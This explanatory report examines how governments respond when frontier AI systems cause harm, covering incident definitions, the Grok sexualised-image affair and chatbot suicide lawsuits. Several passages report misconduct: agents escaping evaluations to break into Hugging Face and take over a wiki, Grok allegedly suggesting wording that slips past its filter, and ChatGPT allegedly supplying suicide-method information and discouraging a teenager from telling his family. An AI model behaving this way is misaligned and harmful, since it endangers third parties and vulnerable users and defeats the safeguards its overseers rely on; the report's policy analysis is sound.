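# How governments choose a response when a frontier AI system causes serious harm

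## The decision a government faces after an AI system causes harm

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, or a product or agent built on one. (An agent is a program that uses a model to take actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little supervision.) When such a system harms someone, a government has to decide how to respond. It can investigate, order someone to restrict the system or switch it off, enforce existing rules or write new ones, leave the matter to the courts, or change what it buys. It can also wait, which in practice often leaves the matter to the courts by default.

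Officials seldom have the facts when they decide how to respond. By late November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, had asked the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about safety incidents that had been in the news for months. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The Commission supervises both companies under the EU's AI Act, but it still had to ask them for this basic information.

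It is also not obvious which public body should act. One event can concern an AI supervisor, a cybersecurity agency, a data-protection authority, the police, and a ministry that runs the same product on its own computers. The EU simplified this a little in July 2026 with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Commission's AI Office is now the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This settles who acts under the AI Act for those systems, but other authorities keep their powers under other laws.

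### Five responses

An *investigative response* uses public powers to establish what happened and who is responsible. *Direct intervention* is an official order that immediately stops, restricts or blocks a particular system. A *regulatory response* enforces existing general rules on developers or operators, or makes new rules. A *liability response* leaves the cost of the harm with those responsible, or assigns it to them, through courts or compensation schemes. A *procurement response* uses the government's position as a buyer to exclude a supplier, suspend its use or impose conditions on it.

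| Response | Who can use it | Usual speed | What it can achieve | Can officials undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigative | Regulators, police and prosecutors, parliamentary committees | Days to open, months to finish | Facts and a responsible party; no immediate protection | Yes, though published findings stay public |
| Direct intervention | A body with a specific legal power over the system, or a court by injunction | Hours to weeks | An end to the exposure, if someone can carry out the order | Yes in law; lost customers and interrupted services may not come back |
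| Regulatory | Enforcement agencies for existing rules; ministries and legislatures for new ones | Months to enforce, often years to legislate | Changed conduct across a whole class of firms | Fines on appeal; statutes only by repeal or amendment |
| Liability | Courts, once a victim or public lawyer sues; legislatures, for compensation schemes | Usually years | Money for victims, evidence through disclosure, some deterrence | Hardly, after a final judgment or settlement |
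| Procurement | Any department or agency that buys the system | Days to months, depending on the contract | Protection of the government's own work; pressure on the supplier | Yes, at the cost of switching twice |

These speeds are rough tendencies inferred from how such powers ordinarily work, and a determined government can act faster. The general pattern matters more than the exact speeds. Direct intervention protects people soonest, so officials are most likely to use it when they know least.

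A government's response also depends on whether someone, usually the developer, can carry out the order. Neilon (2024), in *From Crisis to Control*, lists what a developer can do after release: block particular users, limit how often people can query the model, disable a feature, bar certain uses, or shut the model down. Few or none of these tools work once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because copies then run on machines the developer does not control. An order to the developer of an open-weight model can stop it from distributing more copies but can do little else.

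Governments can combine these responses, and one often prepares for another. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups urged EU leaders to follow the Commission's information requests with stronger steps, from evaluations up to market removal and fines. On that view, an investigation is a first step towards stronger action. A government can equally use an investigation to put off a harder choice, and outsiders can't tell for some time which it is doing.

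### Harm, serious incident and near miss

*Harm* is damage that has happened to people, their rights, their property, infrastructure or the environment. A *serious incident* is an event that meets a statutory test and so triggers legal duties or powers. Much harm never meets that test. A *near miss* is an event that caused little damage but could have caused much more. Governments may learn more about a dangerous system from a near miss than from a small injury.

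The EU's test is in the European Commission's *Article 3*, its online copy of the AI Act's definitions. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- a person dies or suffers serious harm to health;
- critical infrastructure suffers a serious and irreversible disruption in its management or operation;
- someone infringes obligations under EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights;
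- property or the environment suffers serious harm.

Much depends on how the definition's adjectives, such as "serious" and "irreversible", are interpreted. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets them for providers of "high-risk" systems (those in listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment or critical infrastructure). It expressly excludes the parallel reporting duty on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, but both duties use the same definition. Under the draft, a disruption is irreversible if, for instance, it destroys specialised equipment that is not readily available, or essential records that nobody can reliably reconstruct. Damage to property is serious if the property no longer serves its purpose, but the damage must always exceed 5% of the purchase price. The part of the definition covering rights lacks the word "serious",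 so a single small infringement would count on a literal reading. The Commission proposes to limit it to significant, large-scale interference with rights.

The definition is narrow. The part covering infrastructure would seem to exclude a day-long failure of a country's payment system if every record survived. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, object that the definition leaves out many harms that people would ordinarily call serious. They also found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York (from 2027) had made AI-specific incident reporting compulsory. Governments elsewhere learn of such incidents from victims, journalists, other reporting regimes or the company itself.

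The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, instead classifies events first by whether the harm is actual or potential and then by severity (Perset and Aranda, 2024, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*). An *AI incident* is an event that has led to harm. A *serious AI incident* has led to grave harm of much the same four kinds as in the EU's list, and an *AI disaster* is a serious incident that may exceed a community's capacity to cope. An *AI hazard* is an event, such as a near miss, that could plausibly have led to an incident. The OECD's list of harms is also slightly wider than the EU's, as it includes violations of labour and intellectual property rights and harm to communities, and treats an organisation's financial loss as harm to property.

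The AI Incident Database is a public archive of reported AI failures. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an *alleged* harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, it is near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and stops itself. Because the definition covers alleged harm, the archive's editors can record an allegation without deciding whether it is true, whereas an official must decide that before fining anyone.

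### One event under several definitions

Suppose that in January 2028 a developer sells an agent built on its own frontier model, and an electricity distributor in an EU country uses it to control switching on the local grid. Suppose also that this counts as a high-risk use. The obligations for such uses in critical infrastructure would apply by then, since Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. One night the agent issues a wrong command. The table covers five versions of that night, and its EU column is based on the Commission's draft.

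| What follows the command | EU AI Act | OECD | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| A town loses power for six hours, with no injuries or lasting damage | No serious incident, since the disruption is reversible | AI incident | Incident |
| A surge destroys a substation that will take years to replace | Serious incident; developer reports within 2 days | Serious AI incident | Incident |
| A patient dies at home when her ventilator stops | Serious incident; developer reports within 10 days | Serious AI incident | Incident |
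| An engineer notices the command and cancels it in time | No duty to report | AI hazard | Incident, as near harm |
| The agent's own safety limit rejects the command | No duty to report | Arguably an AI hazard | Usually no incident |

The command is the same in every row. In the last two rows, the Act does not require the developer to report to the authorities, although the defect is just as dangerous as in the third row. The developer has two days to report the ruined substation but ten to report the death, and fifteen to report other serious incidents.

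Other laws can apply to the same events. In the first row, the distributor would probably have to notify its cybersecurity authority under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services. That law covers incidents that have caused, or could cause, severe operational disruption, whether or not the disruption is reversible. If an attacker had exploited a flaw in the agent, and the agent counted as a digital product covered by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the developer would face an even faster timetable. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes it as an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, both to cybersecurity bodies.

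Classifying the event as a serious incident also affects the evidence. The European Commission notes that the developer must then investigate without delay and, before telling the authorities, may not alter the system in ways that could spoil a later inquiry into the causes. This creates a conflict between an engineer who wants to patch the system that night and an investigator who wants it untouched, so a government that wants both safety and an explanation has to say which comes first.

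It can be hard to tell whether an event counts as a serious incident under the AI Act. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had submitted a serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, written for a compliance-training firm, argues that the event does not obviously meet the definition, because nobody died and infrastructure kept running. He adds that the AI Act does not mention near misses, though the Code of Practice, a set of commitments that OpenAI signed in 2025, gives them as a reason for companies to reassess their own safety frameworks. This is one commentator's reading, and OpenAI may know of damage it has not made public. If he is right, though, the Commission learned of the event through a report that OpenAI could have argued it did not have to file.

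### What "deployed" covers

People usually say that a company has deployed a model when customers can use it, but Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines more specific terms. "Placing on the market" means first making a system or model available in the EU. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, including use by the company itself. Real-world testing counts as neither if it meets certain conditions. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

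This arrangement works if a model under test stays inside its test environment, but an agent with internet access may not. A developer measuring hacking skill may give an agent real tools and a practice target, and if the barriers around the exercise are weak, the agent can reach a third party's servers. Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, as the independent evaluator METR reported that August. The owner of the servers suffers the same intrusion whether or not the model is on sale.

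Definitions of an AI incident differ in how they treat events during development and testing. Perset and Aranda allow that developing a system can cause harm before it is broadly deployed, though their example is copyright infringement in training. Atherton and McGregor exclude errors that stay within testing and have no consequences, so an error that spreads beyond testing can qualify. California's frontier AI law has a narrower exception. A model that deceives its developer to subvert controls can trigger a reporting duty before any harm occurs, but not if the deception took place in an evaluation designed to elicit it (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

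When judging a government's response, it is sensible to call a system *deployed* if it is in use where it can affect outsiders. It also matters to specify whether the system was released publicly, used internally, or tested with access to real systems. Knowing only that a model is "unreleased" does not tell an official whether it can hurt anyone, because it may still be in use in one of the last two ways.

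### Developer, operator and user

Several parties are usually involved when a model causes an injury. The *developer* trains the model. The *operator* runs it in a particular setting and chooses its instructions, tools and permissions. The *user* gives it a task or talks to it. Under the AI Act, the developer is normally a "provider" and the operator a "deployer", while "operator" covers nearly everyone in the chain, including importers. Often another firm between the developer and the operator builds a product on the developer's model. One company can also be both developer and operator, as when a developer runs its own chatbot.

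The developer knows how it trained the model, the operator knows what permissions it granted, and the user may have the only full account of what followed. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see every sign of harm. They cite a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were service failures and not necessarily injuries, but harm spread thinly over many people should be harder for a monitor to detect.

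Establishing the cause is also difficult. Atherton and McGregor ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The European Commission uses a similar test, which extends to indirect effects such as a doctor's wrong treatment after software misreads a scan. Several causes can pass such a test at once. In the blackout, both the model's error and the distributor's decision to let the agent switch the grid without a human check were necessary. The test identifies these contributors but does not divide the blame among them. The Commission's draft would also exclude harm that results from unexpected use or user error, which gives developers an incentive to describe accidents as misuse.

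The five responses require different amounts of this knowledge. A court generally has to decide who caused what before it awards damages. A regulator with the power to suspend the agent can do so because of the blackout alone, and a ministry can often decline to renew a contract on mere suspicion. An investigation is meant to supply the missing knowledge, but it takes time, and the system may still be running in the meantime.

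A government can choose badly by acting on a mistaken account of the event, or by waiting for a better account while the harm continues. Governments faced this choice repeatedly in 2025 and 2026 and resolved it differently. Did their responses depend on the facts they had, the powers they held, or something else, such as politics? And would it help officials choose if they first named the role the state is playing? Scholars of innovation policy list thirteen such roles, including promoter, gatekeeper and watchdog. Several of the best-documented cases involved little or no proven damage, so they are better evidence of how governments react to a scare than of how they would respond to a catastrophe.

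## Grok's sexualised images: one harm, several national responses

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It has its own app and website, as well as an account on X, Musk's social network. In December 2025 xAI added image editing to Grok. Users of X soon found that they could tag Grok under a photograph of a real woman or child and ask it to remove her clothes or put her in a sexual pose. Grok then posted the result publicly. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* dates the surge in these edits to 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini.

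The case is useful because governments on three continents faced the same product and the same abuse within a few weeks but responded differently. It also harmed real people, unlike several better-known cases of 2026. xAI was both the developer and the operator of Grok, which it had released to the public, although some laws treated xAI and X as separate targets.

### How many images Grok made

The published estimates measure different things. AI Forensics, a European research group, worked from a sample, which Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* describes as 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, starting on 25 December. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) reports that more than half of 20,000 images from the week after Christmas showed people in minimal clothing, some of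 whom appeared to be children. That figure, probably from the same study, gives a share of Grok's output but not the total number of such images.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, of which about 23,000 appeared to depict children. That is one image of a child every 41 seconds, according to a lawsuit described in Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*. The Decoder also gives a figure of at least 1.8 million in nine days, credited to the New York Times and CCDH, but this covers only images of women. These estimates count images, and it is still unclear how many individuals appeared in them or how widely they circulated, according to IBTimes UK's *Oregon and Virginia Sue Elon Musk's SpaceX Under Consumer Protection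 Laws*. The estimates also exclude images that users made privately in the Grok app.

Not every sexualised image is illegal. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls all 23,000 images child sexual abuse material, but legal definitions differ, and an estimate of what the images appear to show cannot establish that they all meet them. Musk's defence in January was that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. That claim covers only nudity, so it could be true even if Grok had made thousands of images of children in underwear. It is harder to reconcile with the news reports, cited by California's attorney general, of photorealistic images of children engaged in sexual activity.

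### What each government did

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January, five days into the surge, and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. X replied on time. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act (Ofcom, 2026). It examined whether X had assessed the risks before changing its service, taken appropriate steps to keep illegal content away from people in the UK, and removed such content quickly, rather than whether particular images were illegal. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can require changes and fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

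In the week that Ofcom first contacted X, the European Commission ordered the company to preserve its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The Commission announced formal proceedings on 26 January in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, and to report to the Commission before they deploy a feature that critically changes those risks. The Commission suspected that X had done neither properly for Grok. X had by then announced new safeguards, but an official told reporters that these had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission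 launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*.

Indonesia and Malaysia went further and temporarily blocked the service. Both acted before California opened its inquiry on 14 January, according to CalMatters' *California orders Elon Musk’s AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026), which describes the measures as bans on X. But The Hans India's *California orders xAI to halt Grok’s non-consensual sexual deepfakes* reports that the two countries blocked the Grok app. A block on Grok alone seems more likely, since a ban on all of X would have been much bigger news. The Hans India gives no legal basis for either block, which makes these responses the hardest to assess.

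California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed his inquiry two days later with a cease-and-desist letter to xAI. California's law fitted the case more closely than the laws available to Ofcom or the Commission. A state ban on pornographic deepfakes, AB 621, had taken effect two weeks earlier, and its author had reminded prosecutors that they could use it. Bonta also relied on the state's criminal law on child sexual abuse material and its law against unfair business practices. He demanded that xAI stop making such images or helping others to make them, and that it tell his office within five days what it was doing about them. The letter was only a warning that a lawsuit may follow, although journalists called it an order. Bonta would have needed a court to compel xAI to comply.

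On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, the Musk company that had bought xAI in February. The Straits Times' *Virginia, Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX* describes them as the first states to go to court, which implies that California had not yet sued. The two states rely on general consumer-protection law and allege that the company misled users about Grok's safety. Before suing, Virginia asked the companies to sign a voluntary undertaking, and they declined. X responded to the suits by saying that the users who made the images had broken its terms. More than a dozen individuals, including the British member of parliament Jess Asato, have also sued over images of themselves, and the company argues in reply that an obviously fictitious image cannot breach anyone's privacy.

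| Government | Formal step | Days after 31 December | Immediate effect | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia | Temporary block | Fewer than 14 | Ordinary access ended | Blocks were temporary |
| United Kingdom | Investigation of X | 12 | None | No provisional decision announced |
| California | Inquiry, then letter to xAI | 14 and 16 | None unless xAI complied | No lawsuit by 23 November |
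| European Union | Proceedings against X | 26 | None | Undecided |
| Virginia, Oregon | Lawsuits | 327 | None before a court order | Newly filed |

### What the company changed

On 8 January X limited image editing on the platform to paying subscribers. Virginia alleges that this raised X's mobile in-app revenue by 18% in one day, while the standalone Grok app remained free and made more graphic images. By 15 January X said it had stopped Grok's account from making intimate images of people. xAI also said it would block images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal".

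These changes worked better for public posts than for private use. Reuters tested Grok on 16 January and found that it still made sexualised images privately on request, according to Free Malaysia Today's *California demands Elon Musk’s xAI stop producing sexual deepfake content* (2026). In early February Reuters got such images even after telling Grok that the subjects did not consent. Virginia's investigators say that shortly before their November lawsuit Grok still turned ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised images without asking whether the subjects consented. They also allege that when Grok refused a request, it named the words that had triggered its filter and suggested others that worked.

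It is impossible to say which government, if any, brought about the January changes. X introduced the paywall after Ofcom wrote to it and in the same week as the Commission's preservation order. The wider restrictions came after the two blocks and within days of the British and Californian inquiries. Bad publicity alone may have prompted the changes.

### Why the responses differed

Differences in legal powers explain much of whom each government pursued. The Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content with each other (such as X), search services, and publishers of pornography. Ofcom explained in an update on 3 February 2026 that a standalone chatbot may be in none of these groups. The Act generally doesn't cover an image that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet or sharing the result with other users. If the image is pornographic, the Act applies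 but requires only age checks. Ofcom could therefore investigate X over an illegal fake image that Grok posted there, but not xAI for making the same image in the Grok app.

Legal powers explain much less about how hard each government pushed. California had a law written for this kind of abuse but had not sued by late November, whereas Virginia and Oregon sued under general consumer law. Ofcom and the Commission also had faster options than an ordinary investigation. Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, on an interim basis if necessary, and the DSA lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases. Ofcom said the law sets a high bar for blocking and that it would weigh the effect on free expression. X's mid-January changes probably made that bar harder to meet, because the power is meant for serious, ongoing non-compliance.

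A government's leverage over the company may explain whether it blocks or investigates. X had 112 million monthly users in the EU when the Commission brought it under the DSA's strictest rules in 2023, and the Commission fined it €120 million in December 2025, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). A regulator with that much leverage can expect the company to respond. A government that expects to be ignored has more reason to block, because local internet providers can carry out a block without the company's help. However, Japanese officials asked X for immediate improvements and had received no reply by 16 January, even though Japan is one of X's largest markets.

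Ofcom secured changes from xAI that it had no power to require. In its October update, Ofcom reports that xAI, after talks, stopped people from using the standalone app to make images of real people in revealing clothes. The company later barred users with UK internet addresses from making or viewing pornographic images in Grok, and stopped its "companion" chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with British users. xAI may have hoped to avoid legislation, since ministers had already said they would look at how to regulate chatbots.

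City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X* quotes Sarah Rogers of the US State Department, who accused Britain of considering a "Russia-style X ban", and Musk, who called the British government fascist. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, pressed Ofcom to finish its investigation quickly. Vergnolle argues that American pressure to scale back the DSA makes the Grok case a test of whether the EU will enforce it at all. She may be right, but the delay alone is weak evidence of political pressure. The Commission opened its first DSA case against X in December 2023 and took two years to fine the company, so ten months without a decision on Grok is not unusual.

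In the United States, officials from both parties acted together at first. Musk is a major Republican donor, yet the attorneys general of Oklahoma, South Dakota and Wyoming joined those of Oregon and Virginia in a letter to xAI, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. The two attorneys general who have sued are both Democrats, but two lawsuits are too few to show a pattern.

### What blocking achieved, and what investigation achieved

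The blocks gave some protection immediately. An ordinary user in Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur could no longer open the service and digitally undress a classmate in a photograph, and neither government had to prove anything about xAI's risk assessments first. While the investigations ran, they protected people only where they prompted xAI to change something.

The blocks left large gaps in protection, however. Anyone with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country, can usually get around a national block. If Indonesia and Malaysia blocked only the app, they may also have missed the main channel of distribution, because the images that CCDH counted were on X. A national block also does not stop a user abroad from making an image of a Malaysian woman, and it does not remove images already posted. CCDH found that nearly 30% of the images of children it had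 flagged were still publicly available on X a week or more later.

How much lawful use people lose depends on what the two governments blocked. People who lose the Grok app can switch to another general-purpose assistant for tasks such as translation, homework or programming. X would be far harder to replace as a source of news and a place for political argument. Ofcom gave this kind of loss as a reason for treating court-ordered blocking as a last resort.

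The restrictions that Ofcom negotiated apply only to UK internet addresses, so a VPN defeats them just as it defeats a block. They were much less disruptive, though, because British adults kept access to the rest of Grok. A targeted restriction is clearly better when the company is willing to cooperate, and a government can still block the service if it is not.

Investigators also found things that a block could not have revealed. Ofcom found that accounts could see some pornography on X without passing an age check, and X fixed this. Virginia alleges that xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the national clearing house between September and December 2025, and that police could not at first use over 90% of them because xAI had left out basic user and location data. Vergnolle found that none of the three risk reports X had to publish under the DSA assessed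 Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a low risk. Evidence like this can support a fine or a lasting change in how the company works, but nearly a year after the surge neither Ofcom nor the Commission had reached a decision.

### The new prohibitions

Before February 2026, British law punished people who shared an intimate image without consent, including an AI-generated one. Since 6 February it has also been a crime to create such an image of an adult or to ask for one, which covers users who request one from Grok. The government had separately announced a ban on "nudification" tools, which digitally undress people, as Geo News' *UK banning deepfake AI nudification apps that have 'no reason to exist'* reports. That announcement came in December 2025, before the surge, so the Grok affair cannot have caused the ban.

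Grok's influence is clearer in the EU. The Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and the ban has applied since 2 December. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, says EU legislators introduced it after the outrage over Grok, whose fake images included one showing Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, said the Commission had lacked the tools to deal with the problem and perhaps the determination, so he wanted to ban the technology instead of reprimanding platforms.

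According to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), the ban covers tools designed to make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers services that lack sufficient protection against such misuse and people who deliberately use AI for it. Lawful nudity is unaffected. For a general-purpose product like Grok, the rule on insufficient protection matters most. Because this rule applies to the AI system itself, a regulator no longer has to show that a large platform mismanaged the spread of the images, and the rule covers standalone apps as well as chatbots on social networks. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

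Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced its existing ones. Her criticism is fair for Grok on X, which she argues the DSA already covered, either as part of X's service or as a related system. It is weaker for images made privately in a separate app, where a law about platforms covers much less.

On the first day of the ban, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. The Commission's AI Office shares enforcement with national authorities, but Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed theirs, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The same day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping undressing apps off their services. It has also published draft guidelines on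 how the ban applies, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

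## Deaths and violence linked to chatbots: leaving the response to courts

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. British and European regulators had laws that at least partly covered Grok's images, but no American agency had the job of finding out whether a chatbot had contributed to a death, as air-accident investigators do after a crash. Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, and most of what the public knows about the case comes from the two sides' court filings.

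Many more suits followed. Families and users filed seven in California in November 2025 alone, and Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents claimants, announced another three in October 2026. Some concern violence against other people, including a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people and wounded six. Other families have sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. The dispute is over what part the chatbots played in the deaths, not whether the deaths occurred. Courts have so far ruled mostly on preliminary points.

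Governments did take some steps. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they checked companion chatbots for harm to children. Since January 2026 a California law, SB 243, has required operators of such chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Even that law relies partly on the courts, because it lets injured users sue.

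### Raine v. OpenAI

Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began discussing suicidal thoughts with it, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. His parents claim that OpenAI was negligent, designed a defective product, and failed to warn parents of dangers it knew about. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family find out.

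*ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, by Orlins, a public defender who openly sides with the family, sets out the figures in the complaint. The parents allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as their son did, and that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. They also allege that the software recognised injuries from an earlier suicide attempt in photographs he uploaded, but that the conversation continued.

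If these figures are accurate, the flags are more damaging to OpenAI than the 1,275 mentions. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Raine to crisis resources more than 100 times, and recommending a suicide helpline presumably counts as a mention of suicide. The flags suggest that OpenAI had software able to detect the danger but had not connected it to anything that would stop the conversation or alert an adult, though they don't show that any employee read the messages.

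The parents also point to a February 2025 change in OpenAI's published rules for ChatGPT, which they say removed self-harm from the list of forbidden content. Raine went from a few dozen chats a day in January to a few hundred in April, and the share about self-harm rose tenfold. The timing fits the parents' account, but a worsening crisis could have produced the same pattern without the rule change.

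OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and attributes it at least partly to Raine's "misuse" of the product. The company argues that he broke its terms of service, used ChatGPT without parental consent, and got around its safeguards by claiming to be writing a story. It also says he told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts had begun at 11, that people he trusted had ignored his requests for help, and that a medication was making him worse.

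The terms-of-service argument looks weak because OpenAI knew that teenagers used ChatGPT, and a product's designer ordinarily has to allow for foreseeable misuse. The evidence about Raine's earlier history is a much more serious defence because it bears on whether he would have died anyway.

No verdict or settlement has been publicly reported, so the allegations and denials remain unresolved. The suit may already have had some effect, however. Thubron reports that OpenAI responded by barring ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, although the company relaxed some other mental-health restrictions a month later.

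### What a claimant has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements:

1. *Duty*: the defendant owed the injured person reasonable care.
2. *Breach*: the defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have.
3. *Cause*: the harm would not have happened without the breach, or the breach was a substantial factor in it, and the connection is close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible.
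4. *Damage*: the claimant suffered a loss that the law compensates.

In a product liability claim, the claimant must still prove cause and damage, but proves a *defect* in the product instead of duty and breach. Courts usually ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether the risks of its design outweighed the benefits when a safer design was feasible. A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. Where liability is *strict*, the maker is liable for a defect no matter how careful it was.

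Strict liability would therefore help the claimants considerably, but American courts may not impose it on AI makers. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks they are unlikely to do so if they regard AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, claimants would have to prove that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the industry has few settled standards of care.

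#### A human act between the output and the death

A chatbot's output harms someone only after a person acts on it, whereas in most product cases, such as those over faulty brakes, nobody chooses the injury. American courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act for which others were not legally responsible. They make exceptions, for example where the defendant was responsible for a vulnerable person's care or caused the mental state that led to the death. Raine's parents need a court to apply or extend such an exception to a company whose chatbot exchanged messages with their son for months.

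When a chatbot user attacks someone else, the case also involves a crime by a person who is not a party to it. In October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the Florida State shooting, arguing that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information it supplied (Field (2026), *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The argument is reasonable for facts anyone could find in a library, but much weaker if a chatbot persuaded a user that a particular person was a threat to him.

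That is roughly the allegation about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His mother's estate has sued in a California state court, and his own estate has sued in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg allowed both suits to continue in April 2026, reasoning that whether ChatGPT's design caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's suicide. The ruling was procedural and settled neither question, but it shows that courts may have to make two separate findings on cause about the same set of conversations.

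#### The logs

Chat logs are the best evidence in these cases, and the company usually has the fullest set. It also has the test results, monitoring records and internal safety discussions. A claimant can demand this material through *discovery*, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. But the company can contest how much it has to produce, and a judge may postpone discovery while considering whether to dismiss the case. In Raine, OpenAI says the complaint quotes the chats selectively. The fuller logs it gave the court are under seal, so outsiders cannot check who is right.

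Claimants may not need to understand the model. Anat Lior, another law professor quoted by Axios, compares such cases to a self-driving car running a red light, where a court can infer fault without examining the software. This inference works well when the output breaks an obvious rule, but a long conversation may contain no single message that breaks one.

The death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, illustrates the difficulty. His parents allege that over three months ChatGPT steered him from the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius towards Nietzsche and nihilism (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). It is hard to see where in a discussion of Nietzsche a court could infer carelessness. The parents also allege that 23 days before his death he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that OpenAI alerted nobody. That is a much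 clearer failure, if they can show that OpenAI had a duty to tell someone.

#### Product or speech

American courts have generally refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that strict product liability did not extend to the book's contents. OpenAI similarly argues in the Florida State cases that ChatGPT is not a product. AI companies can also argue that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers a chatbot's output and users' right to receive it.

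Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app's design, such as a lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. Conway also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

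Her distinction gives claimants a reason to challenge a chatbot's features instead of its words. Letting memory carry a user's despair from one conversation into the next is a design choice, and so is not alerting parents. However, a company will answer that the feature harmed nobody except through the words it produced, and this argument has some merit.

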